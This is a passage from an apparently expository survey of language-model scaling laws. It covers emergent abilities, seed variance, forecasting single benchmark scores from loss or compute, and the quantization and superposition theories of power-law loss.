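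Scores climb gradually after the bend at 2.2, so the bend is also a change of slope rather than a leap. It mainly supports the claim that the ability is unpredictable, since a researcher looking only at models with higher losses would see no trend to extrapolate. The value 2.2 can't be applied to models trained on other text. Du and colleagues didn't repeat the test with continuous metrics on GSM8K, the closest of the four benchmarks to arithmetic.

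The result on exams has some independent support. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also saw flat stretches followed by improvement on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they scored probabilities instead of right answers. Irregular curves are common across benchmarks, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, conclude from earlier work that well-chosen metrics remove some but not all of the irregularity.

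### One training run per size

Most scaling curves have only one training run per size, because large runs are expensive. A jump between two sizes could therefore partly reflect luck. Two runs with the same design and data still differ in their random starting values and the order of the training examples, both of which depend on a number called the seed.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured how much results depend on the random seed. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, some runs handled the longer sums well and others failed, with few in between. By picking particular seeds, Zhao and colleagues could produce a smooth curve or a sudden jump from the same experiment.

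Training only one model per size can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful training run scores 0.90 and a failed one 0.05, and that the share of successful runs rises from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80% over four model sizes. The average score then rises evenly, from 0.22 to 0.39, 0.56 and 0.73. But a developer who trains one model per size sees only scores of 0.05 or 0.90, so the curve jumps at the first size where the run succeeds. It may drop again at the next size if that run fails.

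The real data looked much like this. The most common score jumped at one model size, while the share of runs scoring above 20% mostly rose gradually. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, so pass-or-fail scoring can't explain the gap between them.

They then looked for the same pattern in larger language models. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, runs of the smaller model split into a group that scored near 0% on MMLU and a group that scored 25% or more, while runs of the larger model all scored around 25% or above. The smaller model's loss also showed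 the split, and a statistical test found that so clear a split would have a probability below 0.1% if there were only one group.

A score near 0% is well below guessing and means that the model failed to produce a valid option, so the main split in scores concerns the answer format rather than knowledge of law or history. The resets are also used in place of independent training runs to save compute, and the addition models are very small. Nobody has trained GPT-3 with 200 seeds to see whether its arithmetic varies in the same way.

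Even so, the study weakens arguments based on any single curve. A score may jump suddenly even if the probability of success changes gradually. A single run may still be unpredictable under a smooth metric, because the outcome may depend on the random seed. The best available forecast may be a probability that the next model will have the ability.

Tuning can add to the problem. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are more sensitive than larger ones to training settings such as the learning rate. For models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the sampled settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. A poorly tuned small model could therefore look less capable than a model of its size can be, which would make the improvement from small to larger models look steeper.

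### Forecasting a jump by fine-tuning

When every available model scores at chance, the scores show no trend to extrapolate. Snell and colleagues partly got around this by fine-tuning models, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher loss than prompted ones, so the improvement appears in weaker models. The more examples they used, the weaker a model could be and still beat chance.

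They described the score on a task as

$$\text{score} = B + A \max(E - L, 0),$$

where $L$ is the model's training loss, $B$ is the score at chance and $E$ is the loss at which improvement begins. They then modelled how $E$ moves with the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C.$$

They forecast when a model would succeed from a prompt alone by fitting these constants to fine-tuned models and reducing $D$ to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

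They fitted the formula to copies of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, a public model, saved at different points in its training. They then checked the forecasts against the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted value of $E$ was within 0.1 of the true one. They also measured how early the forecast worked by leaving out the most advanced 3-billion-parameter copies. On MMLU, it worked with models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

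This test used larger models left out of the fit, and it shows that some jumps are foreseeable. The precision of the forecasts is harder to judge. In a separate case, Snell and colleagues equate a difference of 0.15 in loss with the gap between a model with 70 billion parameters and one with 325 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in loss would correspond to an almost threefold error in model size, although many of their errors were much smaller. They also compared several formulas on the same four tasks, so the test of the chosen formula was not fully independent.

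In a separate case, Meta's LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, on the first attempt. Snell and colleagues predicted that a larger LLaMA 2 would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model that large to test. Predicting only four times the compute ahead is also short compared with what is possible once an ability has appeared. OpenAI has forecast scores on such tasks from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

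### Evidence for a new internal mechanism

The benchmark results above don't show how a model produces its answers. GPT-3 could have learned a new procedure for addition between 13 and 175 billion parameters, or become more reliable at one it already had. Both would produce the same scores. The success of fine-tuning doesn't settle the question either. Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that was already there.

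*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers, and presents this as a counterexample to the mirage argument. Changing the metric would not let a shallower transformer solve the problem. But the task was designed to depend on depth, and it's unclear whether three-digit addition runs into any such limit in a model with dozens of layers.

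Zhao and colleagues have the closest evidence for arithmetic. Their one-layer models added numbers of familiar length perfectly but never learned to add longer ones, whatever the model's width. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, but they were the majority only in deeper models. The smallest model that can learn a solution may therefore be smaller than the size at which most runs find it. A benchmark curve with one run per model size usually shows only the larger of these two sizes.

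Other evidence is more indirect. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. Pass-or-fail scoring can't have caused this, and the paper interprets it as an internal reorganisation. But these measures don't identify which part of the network changed.

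A single general skill could also explain many separate jumps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses the view that many supposedly emergent abilities are by-products of in-context learning, the skill of picking up a task from examples in the prompt. The theories mentioned earlier, in which many sudden steps add up to a smooth loss curve, imply separate skills instead. Deciding between these accounts requires examining the internal workings of models of several sizes.

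## Forecasting single tasks: 46 benchmarks re-examined

Developers who pay for a large training run mostly want to know how the model will score on particular tests, regardless of how it produces those scores internally. To forecast a score, they need a scaling law that predicts the model's loss and a second curve that converts the loss into a score.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) fitted both curves in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public text collections (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb) and tested them on 46 tasks. They forecast the average score well, but other researchers later examined the 46 tasks individually and found that fewer than half had improved predictably.

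### From compute to loss to score

The first curve is a version of the Chinchilla law. Many developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. Gadre and colleagues therefore wrote the loss in terms of compute $C$ and the number of tokens per parameter $M$:

$$L = E + \left(aM^{\eta} + bM^{-\eta}\right)C^{-\eta}$$

As in the original law, one term accounts for the effect of too small a model and the other for the effect of too little text. Changing $M$ moves the curve up or down without changing its exponent.

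The second curve has the form

$$y = a e^{cx} + b,$$

where $y$ is the share of right answers and $x$ is the loss on a validation text, meaning a text set aside for comparing models. The constants are fitted afresh, and $c$ is negative, so scores rise as loss falls. The quantity $e^x$ is known as perplexity, which makes this a power law in perplexity with a constant added. The earlier formula for exact-match scoring is the special case with $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c$ equal to minus the number of tokens in the answer.

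With invented constants $a = 4$, $c = -1$ and $b = 0.25$, accuracy rises from 0.37 to 0.45, 0.58 and 0.79 as the loss falls from 3.5 to 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0. Each 0.5 drop in loss adds about 1.65 times as much accuracy as the one before. At a loss of 1.5, the formula gives an impossible accuracy of 1.14. The formula does not cap accuracy at 1, so it works only if the loss stays high enough.

Gadre and colleagues tested the chain on a model with 6.9 billion parameters that they had left out of both fits. Five small models were enough to predict its loss to within 0.7%. Fitting the second curve accurately required adding a larger model, with 1.4 billion parameters. This raised the compute used for fitting about elevenfold, to a twentieth of what the 6.9-billion-parameter model took. The predicted error rate, averaged over 17 tasks, was off by 0.05% of its true value with the added model and by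 10.64% without it.

### Averages and single tasks

The same method was much less accurate when predicting one task at a time. The table gives the gap between the predicted and true error rates of the 6.9-billion-parameter models, as a percentage of the true rate. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the sentence that best continues a description, and in LAMBADA it predicts the last word of a passage. The other two tasks contain science questions.

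| Training text | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 79.6% | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 25.7% | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 82.0% | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 2.94% |

A forecast that is 80% too high is useless for planning, because it would predict a 54% error rate for a model that actually gets 30% of questions wrong.

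Forecasts of averages are more accurate because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If the errors on 17 tasks were independent and about equally large, the error of the average would be about four times smaller, since $\sqrt{17} \approx 4.1$. Errors of 20% per task would then produce an error of about 5% in the average, so the two smallest figures in the last column are probably partly due to luck. The 2.94% error for RefinedWeb and the 3.6% error for a smaller model trained on 900 billion tokens are safer guides.

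The choice of tasks also made the forecasts more accurate. Gadre and colleagues kept only tasks on which some model with 154 million parameters had beaten chance by at least 10 percentage points. When they averaged over all 46 tasks instead, the error was still below 3%. But an average is of little use to a developer who needs a model for one purpose.

Multiple-choice scoring makes forecasting harder because the score also depends on the probability that a model gives to the wrong options, according to *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale* (2024). For example, a larger model might double the probability of the right answer from 0.02 to 0.04 but raise the probability of one wrong option from 0.01 to 0.05. Its loss on the right answer would improve, but it would now get the question wrong. A forecast of accuracy therefore has to account for the wrong options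 too, and average loss on ordinary text contains little information about them.

### What the 46 tasks did

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted Gadre's results for each of the 46 tasks against validation loss and sorted the tasks by the shape of the curve. Only 18 of them, or 39%, followed the exponential form closely. The other 28 fell into five groups.

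| Shape | What the score does as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable (18 tasks) | Rises along the fitted curve |
| Inverse | Falls |
| Nonmonotonic | Changes direction at least once |
| Noisy | Improves, but with wide scatter |
| Trendless | Has no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, then climbs steeply and levels off |

The tasks are established ones, not oddities, and include BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and parts of BIG-Bench. The emergent abilities described in the previous section belong in the last row, and the result suggests that they are one of several kinds of irregularity.

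The 39% is the share of the 46 tasks whose curves fit well over the whole range of models, which is an easier test than predicting the performance of a larger model left out of the fit. The paper also gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so someone else might classify a few tasks differently. However, Gadre's largest model is small by current standards, and many of his models were near chance on the harder tasks, so some tasks that show no trend might show one in larger models. There's no reason to expect the same share for other tasks or model sizes.

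### Changing the validation text or the test format

Developers also use these curves to compare training datasets. They plot task scores against loss for models trained on each dataset, and prefer the dataset whose models score higher at the same loss. The loss is measured on a validation dataset shared by all the models, and Lourie and colleagues found that changing the validation dataset could reverse which training dataset looked better.

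They compared Gadre's models trained on C4 with those trained on RedPajama, using either C4 or a collection of code in 100 programming languages as the validation text. On HellaSwag, the two sets of models lay on the same curve when C4 was the validation text, but the C4 models appeared much better when code was. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the RedPajama models looked better with C4 as the validation text and worse with code.

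Both comparisons used the same models and test scores, and only the horizontal axis changed. C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it has a high loss on code even if it handles English well. That probably explains why its scores look good relative to its loss when loss is measured on code. Comparing scores at equal compute would avoid this problem, since compute doesn't depend on the validation text.

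The format of a test can matter as much. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of Magnusson and colleagues, whose project shared ten tasks with Gadre's. To plot both sets on the same axes, Lourie's team computed C4 losses for 200 saved models from Magnusson's project.

CommonsenseQA changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. Gadre's version offered fewer answer options, and the projects also used different prompts and model designs, so it's unclear which difference was responsible. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in Magnusson's results because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared over Gadre's wider range. MMLU improved in both projects, but the curves differed in shape and noise. Lourie and colleagues excluded another shared task, SocialIQA, because the software Gadre's group used had marked wrong answers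 as right.

Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that two projects may share unnoticed biases. They also limit their conclusion to current practice. They think task forecasting could become routine once people understand it better, as happened with training neural networks, which was once notoriously hard.

### Models trained on the same text

If the training text matters so much, loss should be a better guide to ability when that text is held fixed. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs on the Line* with more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). They varied the training text, network design, method of splitting text into tokens, model size and training settings, and checked whether the curve relating validation loss to test loss changed. Test loss here is the loss on the right answer to each question, ignoring the wrong options.

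The curve was a power law between two losses, each measured from its own floor:

$$L_{\text{test}} = K\left(L_{\text{val}} - E_{\text{val}}\right)^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

Changing the training text shifted this curve substantially, while changing anything else usually made little difference. The next table compares models with about 420 million parameters after 8 billion tokens of training. Llama is a transformer, and Mamba is a state-space model, which processes text quite differently. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and the version of the Pile used here leaves out copyrighted material.

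| Training text | Design | Average validation loss | MMLU loss | HellaSwag loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.51 | 3.23 |

Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same average validation loss, but the C4 model's loss on MMLU was more than twice as high. Changing the model design altered none of these losses by more than 6%. No training dataset was best on every measure, since the C4 models did best on HellaSwag and the Pile models had the lowest validation loss.

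This is good evidence that models with equal loss have similar abilities if they learned from the same text, and it agrees with what Du and colleagues found for models of different sizes. It is weaker evidence about forecasting, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues fitted their curves to all the checkpoints instead of holding back the largest models, and they measured loss on the answers, not accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, their Mamba model always scored no better than chance, yet its test loss followed the power law as closely as it did on other tasks. Even a perfect forecast of that loss would not have given a useful forecast of the score.

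A developer who only wants to choose between two network designs doesn't need the score, though. If both designs learn from the same text, the one with the lower loss at large scale should be more capable. *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper on tuning, relies on this assumption. They fitted loss laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the laws on a model with 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, no law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

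Some forecasts may therefore fail at the first step, because nobody tuned the small models well enough. Lourie and colleagues warn that even with thorough tuning, small errors compound when researchers extrapolate a loss, so they prefer to use small experiments for qualitative questions. Their example was where to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep its activations in a manageable range. Putting them before each block of computation worked better as models grew.

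### GPT-4's coding score

The best-known successful forecast of a task score appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It registered the predictions before GPT-4's training ended, so it could not have adjusted the curve to fit the results.

The forecast skipped the loss and related compute $C$ directly to the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work:

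$$-\text{mean}\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

The logarithm makes progress visible at very low pass rates. In an invented example, the left side is 4.0 for a model with a thousandth of the final compute, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by 40%, to 2.4, 1.44 and then 0.86. For a single problem, these four values correspond to pass rates of 2%, 9%, 24% and 42%. The left side follows a straight line on logarithmic axes, even though the pass rate rises steeply.

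OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because very low pass rates are hard to estimate, and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the forecasts for four other groups were almost as good. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

This was a real forecast of a much larger model's performance, and a stricter test than most of the academic work passed. But OpenAI predicted averages over groups of similar problems, and notes that performance on an individual problem may get worse with scale. The excluded problems were also the ones where a sudden new ability would have shown up. Outsiders can't repeat the forecast because the report doesn't disclose GPT-4's size or training compute.

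### Hindsight neglect and inverse scaling

The same report includes a counterexample from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. In this task, called hindsight neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking. For example, a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50 has an expected loss of $85, so taking it was a mistake even if the player won.

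The prompt contains solved examples in which good bets always won and bad bets always lost. Their answers are correct, but they also fit the wrong rule that a bet was good if it won. The final question describes a bad bet that won or a good one that lost, so the two rules give different answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes inverse scaling more generally to a training objective that makes a tempting wrong answer more probable than the right one. Larger and more confident models may then choose the wrong answer more consistently.

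Accuracy on hindsight neglect fell with scale among earlier models. Extending that trend would have meant predicting an even lower score for GPT-4, but it did much better. OpenAI compares this to a finding by Wei and colleagues, published after their paper on emergence, that some inverse curves turn upwards again at larger scales. These curves are U-shaped, and the turn can't be predicted from the left half alone.

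GPT-4 differed from the earlier models in more than scale, so the reversal may be due partly to its data or post-training. One reversal also doesn't show that every inverse scaling curve will reverse. But whatever the cause, a forecast based on the smaller models' clear trend would have gotten the direction of change wrong.

### Predicting one score from other scores

Most model families have only a handful of sizes, too few to show the shape of a steep curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, therefore combined 77 public models from 21 families. Some families gain more ability than others from the same compute, so Ruan et al. replaced compute with a measure of general ability taken from eight standard benchmarks.

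Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that best account for the differences between models. One sum accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. Within each model family, the main sum rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict the score on a new task from the three sums. Unlike the exponential form, an S-shaped curve can fit the "breakthrough" tasks.

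By default, they fitted the curve to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 and tested it on the 30 trained with more. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute because too many models under the default limit had already mastered the task. The table gives the typical error on the stronger models for four of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The figures are square roots of the published mean squared errors, in percentage points.

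| Task | Forecast from training compute | Forecast from benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Subtracting 3-digit numbers | 25 | 11 |
| Multiplying 2-digit numbers | 35 | 10 |

Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The formulas still predicted the newer models' results well. In another test, they used the results of weaker models to predict how GPT-4 would do on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in a row.

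Emergent abilities look more regular in these results than they do in a single family with five sizes. But forecasting how well a stronger model will do at a task such as subtraction requires its scores on the standard benchmarks, which measure its general ability, so somebody has to train the model first. Forecasting the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet would also require predicting its benchmark scores from compute. Ruan and colleagues say that the method doesn't apply directly to pre-training decisions, and that it ignores the possibility that some models saw the benchmark questions in training.

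### A neural network in place of a formula

If task curves come in six shapes, a single formula won't fit them all. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network to forecast instead. They trained it on 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks. The network takes as input a new model's accuracy so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens, without averaging them into one loss.

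The network's predictions of accuracy were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points on runs left out of its training data. Logistic laws, which use an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from average loss, were off by 3.56 points. The network also did better than these laws on a 12-billion-parameter model and on a design that isn't a pure transformer. The ranges it predicted would contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

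The two numbers are harder to compare than they appear because the methods used different information. The network received the first fifth of each run and predicted the rest. For a run that costs $50 million, the developer would have spent $10 million before getting a forecast. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic laws the true future loss, which was an advantage, but not the new run's early scores. A version of the network that used only those scores, without token probabilities, achieved about 90% of the improvement.

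The average also depends heavily on one benchmark, MMLU. Its 57 subjects appear to be counted as separate tasks among the 66, because that count reproduces the two averages from Hu and colleagues' results for individual tests. On those subjects, the logistic laws had an error of 3.6 points, barely better than the 3.9 from always guessing the average accuracy in the training runs. The network's error was 2.0. On HellaSwag, where accuracy varies more, the network's error was 0.5 points and the logistic law's was 4.0. On BoolQ, every method had an error above 5 points.

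Hu and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score. The network was right 76.6% of the time and the logistic laws 63.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The network is useful for deciding which runs to continue, though it would still choose the wrong one in almost a quarter of cases.

### When to trust a task forecast

A forecast of a single score is most credible when the small models and the large one are trained on the same text, and when the test uses the same prompts, answer options and scoring throughout. The constants in the second curve depend on all of these, so a developer who switches to better training text halfway through has to fit that curve again.

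Several of the small models, spanning a wide range of losses, should also score clearly above chance. Otherwise there may be no trend to fit, as with BoolQ, or the flat part of a steep curve may be mistaken for a lasting inability. When scores are too low, a finer measure, such as the logarithm of the pass rate used by OpenAI, can help if the models succeed at least occasionally.

Distance matters more for scores than for loss, because the second curve magnifies errors in the first. On the invented curve above, an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss shifts the predicted accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points at a loss of 3.5, but by 2.7 points at a loss of 2.0, closer to where the large model will be.

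Developers can check much of this before they pay for the large run by fitting the curve to their smaller models and forecasting the score of the largest model they already have. If the forecast fails, they may be able to predict only an average over many tasks. Even if it succeeds, the curve could still bend at larger scales, as it did for hindsight neglect.

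## Explaining the power law: skills, features and text statistics

Knowing why loss follows a power law might let researchers use the curve's exponent to infer what a model has learned, though developers can extrapolate the curve without an explanation. The available theories give very different accounts of what happens inside the network. In one, a larger model has more skills than a smaller one. In another, both models store much the same concepts, but the larger one stores them with less interference. A more recent theory derives the exponent from statistics of the training text, without referring to concepts.

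### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a rule such as continuing a numbered list, and a network has either learned it or not. Some of these skills help with far more tokens than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. If the skills are in order of how often they help, the theory assumes that skill number $k$ helps with a share of tokens

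$$p_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)},$$

where $\alpha$ is positive. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow a similar law.

To get from these frequencies to the loss, suppose that each token needs only one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on that token by a fixed amount $\Delta$. A model with the first $n$ skills still has the extra loss $\Delta$ on every token that needs a later one. Its average loss above the floor is therefore $\Delta$ times the combined frequency of the missing skills. For large $n$, an integral approximates this sum:

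$$L_n - L_\infty = \Delta\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\propto\; \int_n^\infty k^{-(1+\alpha)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

The result is a smooth power law, even though every skill is all or nothing.

If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills is proportional to model size $N$, and the loss above the floor falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. For data, suppose a network must see at least $\tau$ examples of a skill to learn it. A training set of $D$ tokens contains about $Dp_k$ examples of skill $k$, so the last skill learned, $n$, satisfies $Dp_n = \tau$. Solving for $n$ gives $n \propto D^{1/(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss above the floor falls as $D^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. The data exponent should therefore be smaller than the parameter exponent.

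The table gives an example with invented numbers, in which $\alpha = 0.5$ and learning a skill cuts the loss on its tokens from 4.0 to 1.0. The last two columns show the parameters and data required, relative to those for 100 skills.

| Skills learned | Average loss above the floor | Loss on a task that needs skill 5,000 | Parameters | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.230 | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.073 | 4.0 | 10 | 32 |
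| 4,999 | 0.032 | 4.0 | 50 | 350 |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 1.0 | 50 | 350 |
| 10,000 | 0.023 | 1.0 | 100 | 1,000 |

Going from 100 to 10,000 skills cuts the average loss above the floor tenfold, since $100^{0.5} = 10$. Performance on the task that needs skill 5,000 doesn't improve until the model learns that skill, and then it jumps once. This skill helps with about one token in 920,000, so learning it removes 0.01% of the remaining average loss above the floor.

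The theory also allows for tasks that improve gradually. If a task depends on many skills scattered along the list, its score rises a little each time the model learns one. The score rises steeply if the skills are close together. Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. Developers could use this method to predict when a model will learn a single concept, but they would first have to identify the skill and count the tokens it helps predict.

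### Parity puzzles and gradient clusters

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data designed to satisfy its assumptions. Each input contained 100 random bits and a label naming one of 500 subtasks. For each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The subtask frequencies followed the assumed law with $\alpha = 0.4$. Small networks learned the subtasks suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss was close to a power law in parameters, data and training steps.

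Even in this experiment, the exponents did not quite match the theory. Rare subtasks took less extra training than expected, so the loss fell with training steps at an exponent of about 0.45 rather than the predicted 0.29. The parameter exponent was lower than predicted for small values of $\alpha$ and higher for large ones. The experiment shows that many sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve in a trained network, but it does not show that language models learn this way.

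For language models, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia and recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens. Larger models reached near-zero loss on more tokens, as the theory would suggest. But the losses did not form two groups, one for learned skills and one for missing skills, as they would have if every token needed a single skill. Loss on a few tokens dropped sharply at one model size, while on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Their explanation is that most tokens need several skills. They acknowledge that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation, and that the sharp drops could be noise, since there was only one training run per model size.

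They then tried to find the individual skills. If a model uses the same internal machinery to predict two tokens, training on either should push its parameters in similar directions. They computed these directions, called gradients, for 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped tokens with similar gradients. Many of the groups made sense. For example, one contained numbers that continued a sequence. Most groups, however, consisted of a single repeated token that followed from the context for a consistent reason.

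The group sizes should follow the same law as the skill frequencies. Michaud and colleagues found that Pythia's loss fell with model size at an exponent of 0.083, excluding the largest model they tested, which was off the trend. The plot of group size against rank on logarithmic axes should therefore have a slope of about −1.08. They measured a slope of −1.24 and estimated its uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

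This agreement is very weak evidence. A slope between −1.04 and −1.44 is compatible with loss exponents from 0.04 to 0.44, a range that includes both Kaplan's parameter exponent and Chinchilla's. When Michaud and colleagues applied the same method to the parity puzzles, where the true slope was −1.4, it gave −1.1. They call their measurement quite imprecise and say their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns is discrete.

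The predicted relationship between the two exponents is a better test. Hoffmann's original parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, and the published value was 0.28. Michaud and colleagues considered the evidence from this and other studies too messy to decide the question. Epoch AI's later correction of the Chinchilla fit is further from the theory's prediction. Its parameter exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the fitted data exponent is 0.366, about five standard errors higher. The simplest version of the theory therefore doesn't fit the best-known loss law, though a version in which larger models also learn more from each example might.

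### Interference between features

If features can share dimensions, a network doesn't have to discard some to keep others. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argued that the loss then falls with model size for geometric reasons. Its toy network is almost the same as the one in which Elhage and colleagues had packed five features into two dimensions. Each feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$ in a space of $m$ dimensions, and the network has to recover the features from a single point in that space. In a language model, $m$ is the width, which is how many numbers the model keeps for each token.

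When only feature $j$ is active, with a strength of 1, the readout of feature $i$ is wrong by the overlap $w_i \cdot w_j$, so the squared error is $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$. How small can these errors be on average? For $F$ directions of length 1, the mean squared overlap is at least

$$\frac{F-m}{m(F-1)},$$

which is close to $1/m$ when there are many more features than dimensions.

The $1/m$ can be derived by considering random directions. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so each of the $m$ coordinates has an average square of $1/m$. The overlap with another direction is the coordinate along that direction, so its average square is also $1/m$. Arranging the directions carefully lowers the overlap when there are few features. Elhage's pentagon has a mean squared overlap of 0.375, compared with 0.5 for random directions in a plane. With 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions,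 the lowest possible mean is 0.00098 and the random value is 0.001, so arrangement hardly matters. Doubling the width halves both the squared overlaps and this part of the loss.

Liu and colleagues trained toy networks on 10,240 features, with widths from 8 to 1,024. The loss fell as a power of width, with exponents between 0.89 and 1.01, whether the feature frequencies followed a power law, an exponential curve or a straight line. The exponent rose only when the frequencies were very uneven. In the notation used for skills, it was about $2\alpha$ once $\alpha$ was above 0.5. They observed this rule in their results but did not derive it.

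Adjusting weight decay, a training setting that shrinks a network's weights, suppressed superposition in the toy networks. The networks then kept only the most frequent features, and the loss matched the combined frequency of the missing ones. This is the same sum as in the theory of discrete skills, and it gives the same exponent, with the loss falling as $m^{-\alpha}$. Either explanation can therefore apply to the same toy network, depending on how it is trained.

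### Testing the geometry on language models

Liu and colleagues also analyzed real models from four public families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as features because a model's last layer contains one direction for every token in its vocabulary. Every token had a direction of appreciable length, although there were many more tokens than dimensions. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Chinchilla's exponent for parameter count is equivalent to an exponent of 0.88 for width.

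Token frequencies are some evidence for this explanation over one in which the models drop rare features. These frequencies follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, which corresponds to $\alpha$ near zero. If the models had kept only the most frequent tokens, the loss would have fallen much more slowly than it did.

But tokens are not concepts, because a vocabulary has one entry for each piece of text, while properties such as truth or being written in JavaScript belong to whole passages. The last layer doesn't show how a model stores these properties. Random directions would also produce the $1/m$ trend in the overlaps, which makes the overlaps weaker evidence, and the measurements were too noisy for Liu and colleagues to fit a line to them. The fit to the losses used a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and test text. It included every model, so no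 larger model was left out to test its predictions. The wider models were usually deeper too, so it is hard to attribute the whole improvement to width.

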